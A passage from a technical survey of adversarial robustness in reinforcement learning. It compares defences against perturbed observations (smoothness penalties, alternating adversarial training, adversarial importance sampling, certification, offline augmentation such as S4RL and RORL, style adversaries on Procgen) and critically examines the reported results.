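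In the original tests, the walker trained with the penalty had a return of 2076.1 under the strongest attack. Andam and colleagues trained walkers with the penalty in their own code and tested them against 432 versions of Robust Sarsa, an attack guided by a specially trained critic. The return was 802.6 under the strongest version and 400.9 under the strongest learned adversary that perturbs the readings directly. The two studies used different code and simulator versions, so the drop from 2076.1 may not be due to stronger attacks alone. The difference between 802.6 and 400.9 comes from the attack, since the agents were the same, although returns varied greatly between episodes.

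The penalty depends only on the current step and treats all changes of action as equally bad. In the leaning example, a smoother policy corrects less for a given reading. Cutting the correction from 0.3 to 0.2 times the reading raises the settled lean under attack from 0.075 to 0.1. If the correction is 0.1 times the reading or less, the agent cannot recover from a lean even without an attacker. This may partly explain why the penalty worked much better on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot whose episodes do not end when it falls, than on the walker.

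### Training against a learned adversary

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* proposes alternating between training the adversary and training the agent, with the other frozen each time. The agent trains on episodes played under the adversary's attacks, so its data include the effects of compounding errors. Each record holds the false observation the agent saw, the action it chose in response and the true reward. The policy gradient therefore needs no correction for observations swapped after the action was chosen.

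Sun, Zheng and colleagues used the same cycle with PA-AD as the adversary. Pattanaik and colleagues had earlier avoided alternating schemes because it is hard to find the point at which neither side can improve. An agent may learn to beat the current adversary but remain vulnerable to the next one.

Andam and colleagues found that the agent learned reliably only when they introduced the attack gradually. They trained the adversary at the full budget but scaled down its perturbations when collecting the agent's data, raising them to full strength over the first 75% of training. The original code had no schedule for this. The need for a gradual increase is consistent with the results of Behzadan and Munir, whose agents recovered only when the attacker left most frames unperturbed.

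After the cycle with PA-AD, the walker's return was 5781.4 without attack. It was at least 3736.6 against newly trained PA-AD attackers and at least 4701.1 against the direct adversaries, so protection carried over from one learned adversary to another. Robust Sarsa, which follows a critic's gradient and learns no attack policy, cut the return to 1623.9. This is less than half the lowest return under PA-AD attack, so testing only against the kind of attacker used in training would have overstated the walker's robustness.

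Alternating training with the direct adversary did worse. The walker's return fell to 222.1 under Robust Sarsa and to 379.0 under the type of adversary it had trained with. Andam and colleagues tested each method by itself, but earlier studies had often added a smoothness penalty to alternating training, and those combinations may be stronger than alternating training alone.

### Reweighting clean episodes

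Andam and colleagues' method, adversarial importance sampling, is meant to account for compounding errors without running any episodes under attack. Importance sampling estimates how a new policy would perform from episodes collected with another policy. It gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would produce more often than the other policy, and less weight to those it would produce less often.

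The method first uses convex relaxation to bound how far an attacker could shift the agent's average action at each recorded observation. If the recorded action had a positive advantage, it assumes the shift that makes this action least likely. If the advantage was zero or negative, it assumes the shift that makes the action most likely. Dividing this worst-case probability by the original one gives a weight for the step, and multiplying the weights along the episode gives

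ρₜ = ∏ₖ₌₀ᵗ π_wc(aₖ|sₖ) / π_old(aₖ|sₖ)

Suppose an agent stays upright by taking two good actions, and an attacker could halve the probability of each. The worst-case estimate then counts a quarter of the reward that follows. The training loss combines the usual PPO loss with a term that either raises this estimate or reduces its distance from the clean return. Which version works best depends on the problem.

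Multiplying many weights makes the estimate unstable. If an attacker could reduce the probability of each action by 10%, the product would be 0.12 after 20 steps and about 10⁻⁴⁶ after a full episode of 1000 steps. Andam and colleagues therefore compute the estimate over short windows of an episode, normalise the weights, and increase the budget gradually.

The estimate also doesn't exactly match the return under any real attacker. A real attacker must choose the false observation before the agent draws its action, while this calculation picks the worst shift separately for each action afterwards, which makes each step more pessimistic than a real attack could be. On the other hand, reweighting can't add states that the clean episodes never reached, such as the middle of a fall. The estimate is best treated as a training signal, and its value has to be judged by attacking the trained agents.

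The table gives each agent's return under the strongest of 2328 learned attackers, with budgets of 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d. Earlier studies typically used 30 to 200 attackers.

| Training method | HalfCheetah, clean | HalfCheetah, attacked | Hopper, clean | Hopper, attacked | Walker2d, clean | Walker2d, attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Smoothness penalty | 4903.3 | 3795.7 | 3555.2 | 1128.5 | 6129.0 | 400.9 |
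| Alternating, direct adversary | 5400.8 | 342.6 | 3261.3 | 868.8 | 6132.4 | 222.1 |
| Alternating, PA-AD | 4293.5 | 1933.8 | 3105.9 | 614.5 | 5781.4 | 1623.9 |
| Adversarial importance sampling | 4781.1 | 4111.2 | 2599.9 | 1569.2 | 4626.8 | 2155.3 |

Adversarial importance sampling had the highest return under attack on all three problems, keeping 86% of its clean return on HalfCheetah, 60% on Hopper and 47% on the walker. Its lead was not always clear, however. On HalfCheetah, RADIAL, an earlier method that also uses worst-case action probabilities, came within 83 points, while returns varied by hundreds. In another test, using A3C instead of PPO and the Robust Sarsa attack, adversarial importance sampling scored 996.1 on Hopper and the smoothness penalty scored 992.5.

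On the walker, adversarial importance sampling does better than the smoothness penalty against the strongest attackers. The smoothness penalty does better when the average covers more than the worst 2% of attackers, because only a few attack settings cause its collapse. Andam and colleagues argue that the worst cases should count for more where a rare failure would be unacceptable. They also show that the mean or median over attackers can favour an agent that fails catastrophically against some of them.

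The protection also depends on the budget. When Andam and colleagues raised it from 0.05 to 0.1, the return of the walker trained by adversarial importance sampling fell from 3189.6 to 909.9 under the Robust Sarsa attack. The absolute figures are probably somewhat too high, because they chose each method's training settings using the same attackers as in the final evaluation and trained only three agents per setting. The comparison has no undefended agent, so it ranks the defences but doesn't show how much each one gains over ordinary PPO.

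The smoothness penalty and adversarial importance sampling both learn from clean episodes, yet on HalfCheetah and Hopper both beat the two alternating methods, which play episodes under attack. Attacked episodes contain states that clean data lack, but only those that one particular adversary leads the agent to. A penalty computed over the whole budget covers every direction of attack at the states the agent visits, and this seems to have helped more on two of the three problems. No experiment here compares stored copies with attacked episodes while keeping everything else the same.

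### False images outside the norm ball

All these defences assume that the false observation lies within a small distance of the true one. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed that limit for agents that see through a camera. They used a diffusion model, an image-generating network, to create false frames that look realistic and follow on from what the agent has already seen. In one example from a driving simulator, the false frames leave out the pedestrians at a crossing. The attack cut returns by more than half in various environments and defeated the strongest defences available, including some that use diffusion models to reconstruct the true image.

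They argue that these defences looked strong partly because attacks within a norm limit barely change what an image depicts. In the driving example, an ordinary attack that can change each pixel by up to 15/255 (about 0.06) adds visible noise but leaves the pedestrians where they were.

Smoothness cannot solve this problem, because the agent should act differently at an empty crossing than at an occupied one. If the false frame is exactly what the camera would show at an empty crossing, no policy that relies on that frame alone can act correctly in both situations. The agent would need other information, such as readings from a second sensor that the attacker does not control. However, the attacker in these tests has unusually good access, with a copy of the agent's policy and defences and a live view of the true state.

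### What a certificate guarantees

A defence that survives many attacks may still fail against a stronger one. Certification aims to provide a guarantee by computing a lower bound on the agent's return under any attack within the budget. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes several earlier approaches, including CARRL, which computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over all observations within the budget and takes the action with the highest bound. This protects against false readings only to the extent that the network's Q-values are correct.

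Li and colleagues certify the return of a smoothed policy, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before choosing an action. If the noise is large compared with the perturbation, the noisy observations have similar distributions with and without the attack, which limits how far the attacker can change the distribution of whole episodes. They then use convex optimisation to find the worst outcome consistent with that limit. The result applies only to the policy with the added noise.

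Earlier certificates mostly covered the expected return, while theirs covers a version that penalises variation:

U = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], with β < 0

R is the discounted return. For small β, U is roughly the mean of R plus β/2 times its variance. If an agent earns 10 or 0 with equal probability, its mean return is 5, but U is 3.8 at β = −0.1. When β is negative, U is never higher than the mean return, so a lower bound on U is also a lower bound on the mean return.

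Li and colleagues found that training agents to avoid risk generally raised the certified bound, especially at large budgets. Too much risk aversion made the agents overly cautious and lowered the bound again. The best degree of risk aversion for training may differ from the one used in evaluation, so they choose the two separately.

The certificates' budget limits the attacker's total perturbation over the whole episode, measured in any Lp norm with finite p, such as L2. In the walker tests, the attacker could instead change each reading by up to 0.05 at every step. Over 1000 steps and 17 readings, those changes can reach an L2 length of 0.05 × √17,000, or about 6.5, so a certificate would need at least that budget to cover them all. A certificate with an L2 budget of 1 would cover an attacker who shifts every reading at every step only if each shift stays below about 0.008.

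## Does adversarial augmentation help agents that learn from a fixed dataset?

In the first large study of agents trained on fixed datasets, small perturbations of observations raised scores considerably. Random noise produced most of the gain on walking and running tasks, but when other researchers repeated the noise version, it barely changed the scores. Adversarial perturbations did clearly better than noise on robot-arm tasks, but this result comes only from the first study.

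In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains on stored records and does not act in the environment until training is over. The records may come from human demonstrations, an earlier policy or random actions. This approach suits problems such as driving, where trial and error is dangerous. However, the agent cannot play training episodes under attack, so the designer can only perturb observations already in the dataset.

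The main difficulty is that the critic has to estimate the value of actions that are missing from the dataset. Suppose the records for some state contain one action, worth 10, and every other action is worth 8. If the critic's estimates for those other actions are off by up to 3 in either direction, the highest may be close to 11, and the policy then prefers that action. The training target for the previous step also includes this inflated value, so the error spreads backwards through the data. An online agent would try the action, earn less than expected and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try it.

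Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a common offline algorithm, counters overestimation with a loss term that lowers the estimated values of randomly sampled actions. Its critic can still overfit the recorded observations and give very different values to nearly identical ones.

### Averaging the critic over perturbed copies

S4RL, the method of Sinha and colleagues, tries to smooth out these differences. For each record, the program makes two altered copies of the observation s and two of the next observation s′. It then computes the critic's error from the averages:

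δ = r + γ · ½[Q(s′₁, a′) + Q(s′₂, a′)] − ½[Q(s₁, a) + Q(s₂, a)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the copies of s, s′₁ and s′₂ are the copies of s′, and a′ is the next action. Training reduces δ², although the printed formula omits the square.

Training a critic on the average of its estimates at two randomly perturbed copies of each observation favours estimates that vary little around that observation. If the target is a fixed number y, and the estimates at noisy copies have mean m and variance v, the expected squared error is (m − y)² + v/2, so the critic can lower its loss by reducing v. With one copy, the last term would be v. Averaging two estimates therefore makes each update steadier but halves the penalty on variance.

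S4RL trains the policy only on the original observations, so the policy benefits indirectly, through a critic with fewer false peaks in its value estimates. This is a reason to expect better return on unperturbed observations, but little protection from attack.

For the adversarial version, Sinha and colleagues give the update

s̃ = s + ε ∇ₛ J(π(s))

They describe ε as limiting the perturbation to a small ball around s, but the formula doesn't normalise the gradient, so ε is a step size. At their setting of 0.0001, a gradient of length 10 moves the observation by 0.001 and one of length 100 moves it by 0.01. Doubling every reward would leave the task unchanged but would eventually double the critic's values and gradients, and therefore the perturbation.

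The objective J is also unclear. The text calls it the policy evaluation update, which would make it the critic's training error, but cites the formula for policy improvement, which is Q(s, π(s)). If J is the training error, the step moves the observation towards a larger critic error. If J is Q, the plus sign moves the observation towards a higher estimated value, whereas an attacker trying to lower the value would subtract the gradient. Training the critic on this new observation, with the target from the original record, would then reduce an overestimate there. Later researchers describe the method as using the gradient of Q, which fits the second reading.

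Neither reading explains how the two copies differ. The formula contains no random term, so they would be identical unless the program samples different actions from the policy when it computes the gradients.

### Clean return on locomotion and manipulation

Sinha and colleagues added seven kinds of augmentation to CQL and tested them on 12 locomotion datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. The datasets were collected in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker by policies of different quality. Scores are normalised so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. Averaged over five runs per dataset, CQL scored 49.96 alone, 60.57 with Gaussian noise and 61.6 with adversarial steps.

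The individual scores printed for Gaussian noise actually average 61.07, so the adversarial advantage is about half a point. The adversarial version scored higher on seven datasets and Gaussian noise on five. Uniform noise averaged 59.65, and mixing each observation with the next one averaged 56.73. On these tasks, almost any small local change seems to provide most of the benefit. Cruder changes lowered the average, to 45.31 when a random reading was set to zero and to 47.73 when two similar readings were swapped.

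The pattern was the same with BRAC, an offline algorithm that keeps the policy close to the one that collected the data. Its average score over the 12 datasets was 31.4 without augmentation, 40.8 with noise and 41.3 with adversarial steps. About half of the gain from noise came from one Hopper dataset, on which BRAC scored 0.8 without augmentation.

The adversarial version had a wider lead on manipulation tasks, where a simulated robot arm has to reach a target or move an object. The table gives success rates in per cent for CQL on five such tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. It also includes results for two standard ways to prevent overfitting: dropout, which switches off random parts of the critic during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights.

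| Task | CQL alone | Dropout | Weight decay | Gaussian noise | Adversarial step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reach | 77 | 68 | 79 | 84 | 93 |
| Reach around a wall | 54 | 43 | 51 | 78 | 88 |
| Sweep into a hole | 32 | 22 | 34 | 63 | 79 |
| Close a door | 21 | 18 | 21 | 30 | 39 |
| Push | 12 | 4 | 9 | 27 | 35 |

Dropout lowered success on every task, and weight decay made little difference. This suggests that S4RL does more than reduce overfitting, although Sinha and colleagues report only one setting each for dropout and weight decay. Noise accounts for about 60% of the average gain on these tasks, compared with over 90% on locomotion. Noise still did worse than the adversarial version when its scale was changed, so a poor choice of noise level is unlikely to explain the difference.

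Sinha and colleagues expected the adversarial direction to matter more when observations have many dimensions and random noise is less effective. Results on other complex tasks fit this. In a simulated kitchen, the score for completing a full set of tasks rose from 43.8 to 77.1 with noise and to 88.1 with adversarial steps. But these tasks differ from locomotion in many ways besides the number of dimensions, and Sinha and colleagues did not match the lengths of the noise and the adversarial steps. With 17 dimensions, their noise has a typical length of about 0.0012, and an adversarial step has that length only when the gradient's length is about 12.

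All these figures are returns or success rates measured with unperturbed observations in the environment that produced the data. They therefore don't directly measure robustness, although Sinha and colleagues describe the learned policies as more robust. The study does test a modest form of generalisation, because a deployed agent meets states that its dataset lacks.

The tables also give no spread between runs, which makes a half-point difference impossible to interpret. The CQL scores on D4RL come from an earlier paper, so differences in code or training could explain part of the apparent gain from augmentation. The comparison between noise and adversarial steps avoids this second problem because Sinha and colleagues ran both.

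### A smaller gain in later tests

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *GTA*, repeated the noise version of S4RL at the original noise level with four offline algorithms and eight runs per dataset, and trained the unaugmented agents themselves. On nine locomotion datasets, noise raised CQL's average score from 78.55 to 78.87. It raised TD3BC's average by a similar amount, lowered IQL's slightly, and lowered MCQ's from 84.52 to 81.69. The standard deviations of these averages were mostly between 2 and 4 points, so none of the small changes is convincing. Most of the drop for MCQ came from two datasets whose results varied widely between runs.

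The scores that Sinha, Mandlekar and Garg published for the same nine combinations of robot and data type imply a gain of about 11 points from noise. The later study's CQL agents scored higher without augmentation than the original agents did with it, even the adversarially augmented ones, which averaged about 72. The two studies may have used different versions of the datasets, so their absolute scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the simplest explanation is that the copied baseline was weak and better-tuned CQL leaves little for noise to improve.

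Later results on harder tasks were mixed. With IQL as the base algorithm, noise raised the average on maze tasks from 52.04 to 53.99 but lowered it on kitchen tasks from 50.23 to 48.7. Lee and colleagues did not test the adversarial version, so its advantage on manipulation remains unconfirmed. Their own method uses a diffusion model to generate new stretches of experience and steers them towards higher rewards. It raised the locomotion average for CQL to 85.27, which suggests that the datasets mainly lacked good behaviour, which small changes to recorded observations cannot supply.

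### Offline agents under attack

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) tested offline agents under attack in *RORL* and identified a risk in smoothing the critic. Suppose the dataset contains a walker leaning by 0.99 radians, just short of the limit at which the episode ends. A perturbed copy might show a lean of 1.01. Smoothing trains the critic to give both observations nearly the same value, even though a walker that really leans by 1.01 has fallen. The critic can therefore assign high values to dangerous states near the recorded ones, and an offline agent can't discover the mistake.

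RORL therefore combines smoothing with pessimism. It trains ten critics and adds three terms to the usual losses. One is a smoothness penalty on the policy, similar to the penalty Zhang and colleagues used for online agents. Another smooths each critic, using the difference δ = Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a) between its estimates at a perturbed observation ŝ and at the original:

0.8 δ² if δ > 0, and 0.2 δ² if δ < 0

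An overestimate at ŝ is thus weighted four times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. The third term lowers the value of the action â that the policy would choose at ŝ. Its target is Q(ŝ, â) − λu, where u is the standard deviation of the ten critics' estimates and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The target barely changes when the critics agree, but if their estimates have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the target with λ = 1 is about 80.

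RORL finds ŝ for the smoothing terms by drawing 10 or 20 random points within an L-infinity budget and keeping the worst. This is a weak search in 17 dimensions, but training with a gradient search gave similar robustness. On the walker, Yang and colleagues compared using the worst point with averaging the penalty over all the points. Using the worst point protected better against large perturbations but made the policy more cautious at small budgets. This is fairly direct evidence that choosing harmful perturbations helps offline agents under attack, although it covers only one dataset.

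The attacks used budgets from 0 to 0.3 on normalised readings. The table gives the normalised return averaged over these budgets, for agents trained on data from a medium-quality policy. EDAC is an earlier offline method that also uses several critics. The last two columns show results under the critic attack, the first using the worst of 50 random points and the second using gradient search from 20 starting points.

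| Robot | Agent | Random noise | Critic attack, random search | Critic attack, gradient search |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | RORL | 58.6 | 43.5 | 28.2 |
| HalfCheetah | EDAC | 59.2 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
| Walker2d | RORL | 94.1 | 71.0 | 43.3 |
| Walker2d | EDAC | 95.1 | 62.1 | 35.9 |
| Hopper | RORL | 84.8 | 51.5 | 34.7 |
| Hopper | EDAC | 72.2 | 38.3 | 23.7 |

RORL did better than EDAC under every critic attack, but its advantage under gradient search was only 3 to 11 points. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to RORL, because its smooth critic gives the attacker a more useful gradient. When Yang and colleagues attacked EDAC's walker using RORL's critics, the gap between the two agents grew from 37.3 to 51.2 points under random search at the largest budget. They did not use a learned adversary or Robust Sarsa, either of which might lower all the scores further.

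On the walker, the pessimism term contributed most to RORL's robustness. RORL's score averaged over all the attacks was 71.2, and it fell to 68.7 without critic smoothing, 65.3 without policy smoothing and 45.2 without the pessimism term. Applying the pessimism term only to the original observations gave 52.4. The perturbed observations therefore helped most as inputs on which to lower the critic's value estimates, whereas in ordinary augmentation the altered copy keeps the original label. HalfCheetah did not need the pessimism term, because using ten critics already made the value estimates cautious enough.

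Smoothing alone did little for other offline algorithms. It slightly improved IQL's robustness on the walker and Hopper and had little effect on HalfCheetah. Adding it to EDAC on the walker helped a little against the largest perturbations but made performance under attack worse overall. Yang and colleagues also tested S4RL under attack by adding it to PBRL, an algorithm that already penalises uncertain values. It made the walker slightly more robust and had little effect on HalfCheetah. S4RL therefore gave much less protection than its gains in clean return might have suggested.

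RORL also scored well without an attacker. Trained with much smaller perturbations of 0.001 to 0.01, it averaged 85.7 over 15 locomotion datasets, compared with a published average of 82.9 for EDAC. On the walker, removing the pessimism term lowered the clean score almost to that of a plain ensemble of critics, so even this gain owes a good deal to pessimism and not just to adversarial smoothing.

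### Work in 2025 and 2026

*Adversarial* has other meanings in offline reinforcement learning. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025) trains a model of the environment and uses an adversarial player to shape the simulated experience. The method does not perturb recorded observations, so its results have little bearing on S4RL.

*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) studies attacks that alter the agent's actions. It argues that an offline agent cannot adapt to such attacks unless the dataset already contains suitable actions and their outcomes, and therefore adds a period of online training. Observation attacks cause a similar problem when they push the agent into states the dataset does not cover.

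Gao, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation*, create new records without adversarial examples, by moving part of the way from one recorded state to a close neighbour. The neighbour can be an adjacent step in the same episode or the nearest state in the dataset. The method moves the action, reward and next state towards the neighbour's values by the same fraction. For example, if one record shows a walker earning a reward of 2.0 at a speed of 2.0, and the neighbouring record shows a reward of 2.2 at a speed of 2.2, the halfway record has a reward and a speed of 2.1. S4RL would change the speed but keep the original reward.

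The fraction is a random number between 0 and the distance to the neighbour, up to a set maximum. That distance is the largest difference between the two records in any one reading. If the neighbour is 0.1 away, the record moves at most 10% of that distance, or 0.01. Gao and colleagues keep the moves short because the bound they derive on the error in the learned dynamics grows with the distance between the original and the new record.

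Adding records interpolated between recorded states reportedly improves clean performance on limited datasets. It also reportedly makes the agent more robust to noise and to attacks, whether or not the attacker has access to the agent's network. One argument for interpolating instead of using adversarial samples is that adversarial samples make training more complex and may lower performance without attack. However, interpolation only creates points between recorded states, so it would not directly prepare the agent for an attacker who combines readings that never occur together, such as an upright torso angle with the joint angles of a falling robot.

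## Does it help agents in levels, scenes and dynamics they have not seen?

Agents trained with small adversarial perturbations beat ordinary agents on unseen game levels in one study and did worse in another. Training with adversaries that change colours and textures has worked better in some comparisons, though the adversary itself seems to account for only a modest part of the gain. The favourable results for changed dynamics date from 2017 and come from simple simulated control problems. All these scores are clean returns, meaning they were measured without an attacker.

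### Unseen levels in Procgen

Procgen is a set of sixteen video games in which a program generates the levels. Levels differ in layout, objects and colours, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others. *Adaptive Data Exploitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a common protocol. The agent receives 64 × 64 colour images, chooses among 15 actions, and trains on 200 levels of the game's easy mode. It then plays levels drawn from the full range the program can generate, without further training (a zero-shot test).

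The gap between scores on training and test levels varies widely between games. In *Adversarial Style Transfer for Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman and Xue, 2023), ordinary PPO agents averaged 8.19 on the training levels of BigFish but only 2.24 on new ones. In FruitBot, they averaged 27.26 on the training levels and 24.40 on new ones, which leaves only a small gap for a better method to close.

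### PAADA

Zhang and Guo (2021), in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Policy-Aware Adversarial Data Augmentation*, applied adversarial augmentation to this problem. Their method, PAADA, starts from a recorded observation sₜ, action aₜ and reward rₜ, and searches for the observation s that minimises

log π(aₜ|s) · (rₜ − V(s)) + c‖s − sₜ‖²

The first term is the policy-gradient objective, with rₜ − V(s) as the advantage estimate. The second term penalises distance from the original observation, with weight c = 0.01, and replaces a fixed perturbation budget. The program takes up to 50 gradient steps of size 10 for each observation. If the gradient of the first term stayed constant, the search would settle at a distance of 50 times that gradient's length. An observation would therefore move ten times as far if the objective were ten times as sensitive to it.

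The action and reward stay as recorded. Zhang and Guo train the agent with ordinary PPO for the first 50 of 3054 epochs, so that the policy has learned something before the perturbations begin. After that, they replace a random half of the transitions in each trajectory with their adversarial versions. They mix original and adversarial transitions within a trajectory because training on a whole adversarial trajectory after the original could pull the policy in very different directions.

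The agent chose every action from the original observation, so the update has the bias that perturbed copies cause in PPO. The advantage formula causes another problem because it defines rₜ as the reward at a single step. Suppose the critic expects a total future reward of 5 and the agent receives nothing at this step. The estimated advantage is then −5, even if the action was excellent. The search minimises −5 · log π, so it finds an observation that makes that good action more likely. In a game with rare rewards, this would happen at most steps. The problem disappears if rₜ in the code is the total reward from that point on.

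Zhang and Guo compare PAADA with mixreg, an earlier method that uses no adversary. Mixreg blends two randomly chosen observations and their training signals in the same proportions. If it takes 90% of one image with an advantage of 2 and 10% of another with an advantage of −1, the blended observation gets an advantage of 1.7. The blended image usually shows an impossible scene, with faint objects from one level laid over another. Zhang and Guo also apply this blending, which they call mixup, to trajectories that already contain adversarial observations.

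The table gives the mean normalised return on the games Climber, Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot. A return of 0 corresponds to a trivial policy and 1 to the best possible score.

| Training levels | PPO | mixreg | PAADA | PAADA with mixup |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 500 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Half | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| A quarter | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Adversarial augmentation alone beat PPO in every setting, but its mean never exceeded that of mixreg, which blends random pairs of images instead of computing an adversarial perturbation for each one. It did better than mixreg in only three of the twelve combinations of game and setting: Climber with half and with a quarter of the levels, and StarPilot with half.

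Adding the adversary to the blending raised the mean by 0.04 with all the levels, by 0.02 with half and not at all with a quarter. On these averages, the combination's advantage over mixreg was smallest in the hardest setting, although Zhang and Guo claim it is greatest there. About four-fifths of the lead with all the levels came from Climber, where the combined method scored 6.79 and mixreg 5.31.

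Problems with the experiment also make the size of the effect hard to judge. The stated spreads describe variation over the last 100 test epochs, so they don't show how much separately trained agents would differ. Zhang and Guo collect as many trajectories per epoch as there are training levels, so halving the levels also halves the agent's experience, which may explain part of PPO's fall from 0.22 to 0.08. They also describe the test levels inconsistently, as the full set of 500 in one place and as unlimited in another. If the first is correct, the agents in the top row of the table had already trained on every test level.

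### A network that learns to perturb

In *Adversarial Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman and Xue, 2023), a second network takes the place of the gradient search. This perturber network receives an observation x and outputs an altered version x′. Its training minimises

‖x − x′‖² − KL(π(·|x) ‖ π(·|x′))

so it learns to make small changes that greatly alter the agent's action probabilities. The agent minimises its usual PPO loss plus the same KL term. This is the smoothness penalty of Zhang, Chen and colleagues again, with a learned perturbation instead of a separate search for every observation.

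Rahman and Xue tested the method on simulated robots that receive sensor vectors. Six tasks used a four-legged robot or a dog with many joints. Another six used simpler robots with 14 or 18 sensor readings, which they extended to 32 by adding copies with added noise of standard deviation 1. The table gives the average score as a multiple of PPO's, with ten runs per task. RAD here means multiplying the readings by a random factor, as Laskin and colleagues did, and DrAC uses these scaled readings to regularise the policy and the critic.

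| Tasks | PPO | RAD | DrAC | With perturber network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Many joints | 1.00 | 1.64 | 1.68 | 1.81 |
| Extra noisy readings | 1.00 | 6.28 | 3.22 | 7.95 |

The factor of 7.95 is misleading. PPO scored only 1.4 on one Hopper task and 9.61 on another, so even modest scores on these tasks are about 22 and 16 times PPO's. Over the other four noisy tasks, the perturber network scores on average 2.6 times as much as PPO, and RAD 2.4 times. Rahman and Xue also scale the observations randomly before the perturber receives them, unless they specify otherwise. RAD is therefore a fairer baseline than PPO, and the perturber's advantage over RAD is small.

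Training and testing use the same robots and the same kind of noise. The results suggest that the perturber helps an agent learn to ignore useless readings, but they don't show how well the agent performs in new conditions.

### Why a tiny change may not reach a new level

Lee and Hwang (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adaptive Augmentation for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, tested RADIAL, an attack defence that trains against small worst-case perturbations, on unseen Procgen levels. After 25 million steps, it had the worst average rank of eight methods over eight games (7.00, against 4.75 for PPO). It scored 12.43 on StarPilot, against 27.53 for PPO, and 2.81 on Climber, against 7.00 for PPO. It beat PPO only on Maze and Dodgeball, by small margins.

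Lee and Hwang attribute this to RADIAL protecting against adversarial noise without exposing the agent to diverse scenes. Alternatively, the defence may have slowed learning, since an agent that plays badly everywhere also has a low test score. The result contradicts any general claim that resistance to small attacks carries over to new levels, but it comes from only three runs per game.

The difference in scale between adversarial perturbations and changes of level supports Lee and Hwang's explanation. If one level has a blue background with RGB values of (0.1, 0.2, 0.8) and the next has a brown one at (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), the blue value changes by 0.7. An attacker limited to 0.01 per pixel can cover a seventieth of that distance. A policy can choose the same action for every image the attacker can produce from the blue level and still act quite differently on the brown background.

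Training against small perturbations may not specifically reduce an agent's reliance on irrelevant features. Suppose an agent decides whether to jump using the score z = p + b, where p measures how near an obstacle is and b is the brightness of the background. Brightness has a positive weight only because obstacles happened to appear in the brighter training levels. If an adversary can change each input by up to 0.01, it can shift z by up to 0.02, with each input contributing half. A penalty on this shift reduces both weights equally, so it weakens the agent's response to obstacles as much as its reliance on brightness.

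Now suppose the adversary may change only the brightness, but by as much as 0.7. It can shift z by 0.7, and the whole penalty falls on the brightness weight. The agent can reduce that weight to zero and still respond fully to obstacles. An agent trained on large changes that preserve the meaning of the scene can therefore learn which information to ignore, whereas a small limit on every pixel penalises the use of useful and accidental information alike.

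This approach requires some prior knowledge of what is irrelevant. If the colour of a key determines which door it opens, changing the colour changes the correct action, which breaks the assumption that augmentation preserves labels. Changing the style also can't prepare an agent for a maze layout that requires a different route.

### Adversaries that change style

Lee, Ahn and Park (2022), in *Style-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, change the network's internal features instead of the pixels. Each feature channel is a grid of numbers that indicates where a certain visual pattern appears. Its mean μ and standard deviation σ partly reflect the image's style, such as its colour and texture. Their method, SAR, replaces both with values from a generator network:

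z_adv = γ_adv · (z − μ)/σ + β_adv

Suppose a channel contains 2, 2, 6 and 2, with a mean of 3. If the generator doubles the spread and sets the mean to 10, the channel becomes 8, 8, 16 and 8. The third location still stands out, so the network can still find the object there. The generator learns to maximise the KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities before and after the change, and the policy learns to minimise it. The generator's loss doesn't limit the size of the change, but the content is protected because the generator can only rescale and shift whole channels.

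SAR also mixes the styles of different observations, without an adversary. After 100 million steps on eight Procgen games, its average rank among eight methods was 2.9, compared with 4.9 for PPO and 3.1 for UCB-DrAC, which selects among ordinary augmentations during training. SAR had the highest score on StarPilot and BigFish. Its lead over UCB-DrAC is too small to be convincing, because there were only three runs per game and the scores varied widely.

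Lee, Ahn and Park measured how much the adversary contributed on StarPilot. SAR scored 27.44 without the adversarial loss and 28.92 with it, a difference well within the spread between runs (4.60 for the full method). Adding random blocks of colour to the images raised the score further, to 33.72, a gain about three times as large as the adversary's.

Their other benchmark, the Distracting Control Suite, changes the colours, the camera angle and the video behind a simulated robot. SAR had the best average rank under these distractions, but every method did poorly on the harder tasks. On the walking task with strong distractions, SAR scored 112, compared with 85 for SAC, the algorithm it builds on, and 80 for DrQ, which uses ordinary augmentation. Without distractions, DrQ scored 930 and SAR only 325. Lee, Ahn and Park suggest that the training scenes may have contained too few styles for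 the agent to keep up with the generator.

Lee and Hwang later tested SAR on the same eight Procgen games with 25 million steps. Its average rank was 5.38, worse than PPO's 4.75. They attribute this to the time the generator needs before it produces useful changes. The original result may therefore depend on much longer training.

Rahman and Xue's style-transfer method uses a pretrained image network and a clustering algorithm to sort the agent's recorded frames into three groups by appearance. A generator then learns to redraw a frame in the style of another group. One loss term penalises redrawn frames that cannot be turned back into the original, which discourages the generator from erasing important objects. The generator also learns to redraw frames so that the agent changes its action, while the agent learns to keep its action the same. In the sample images, backgrounds and object textures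 change, but most of the game's content remains recognisable.

Rahman and Xue tested the method on all sixteen games, with three runs and 20 million steps for each. The table gives the average scores for six of them.

| Game | PPO, training | Style transfer, training | PPO, new levels | Style transfer, new levels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
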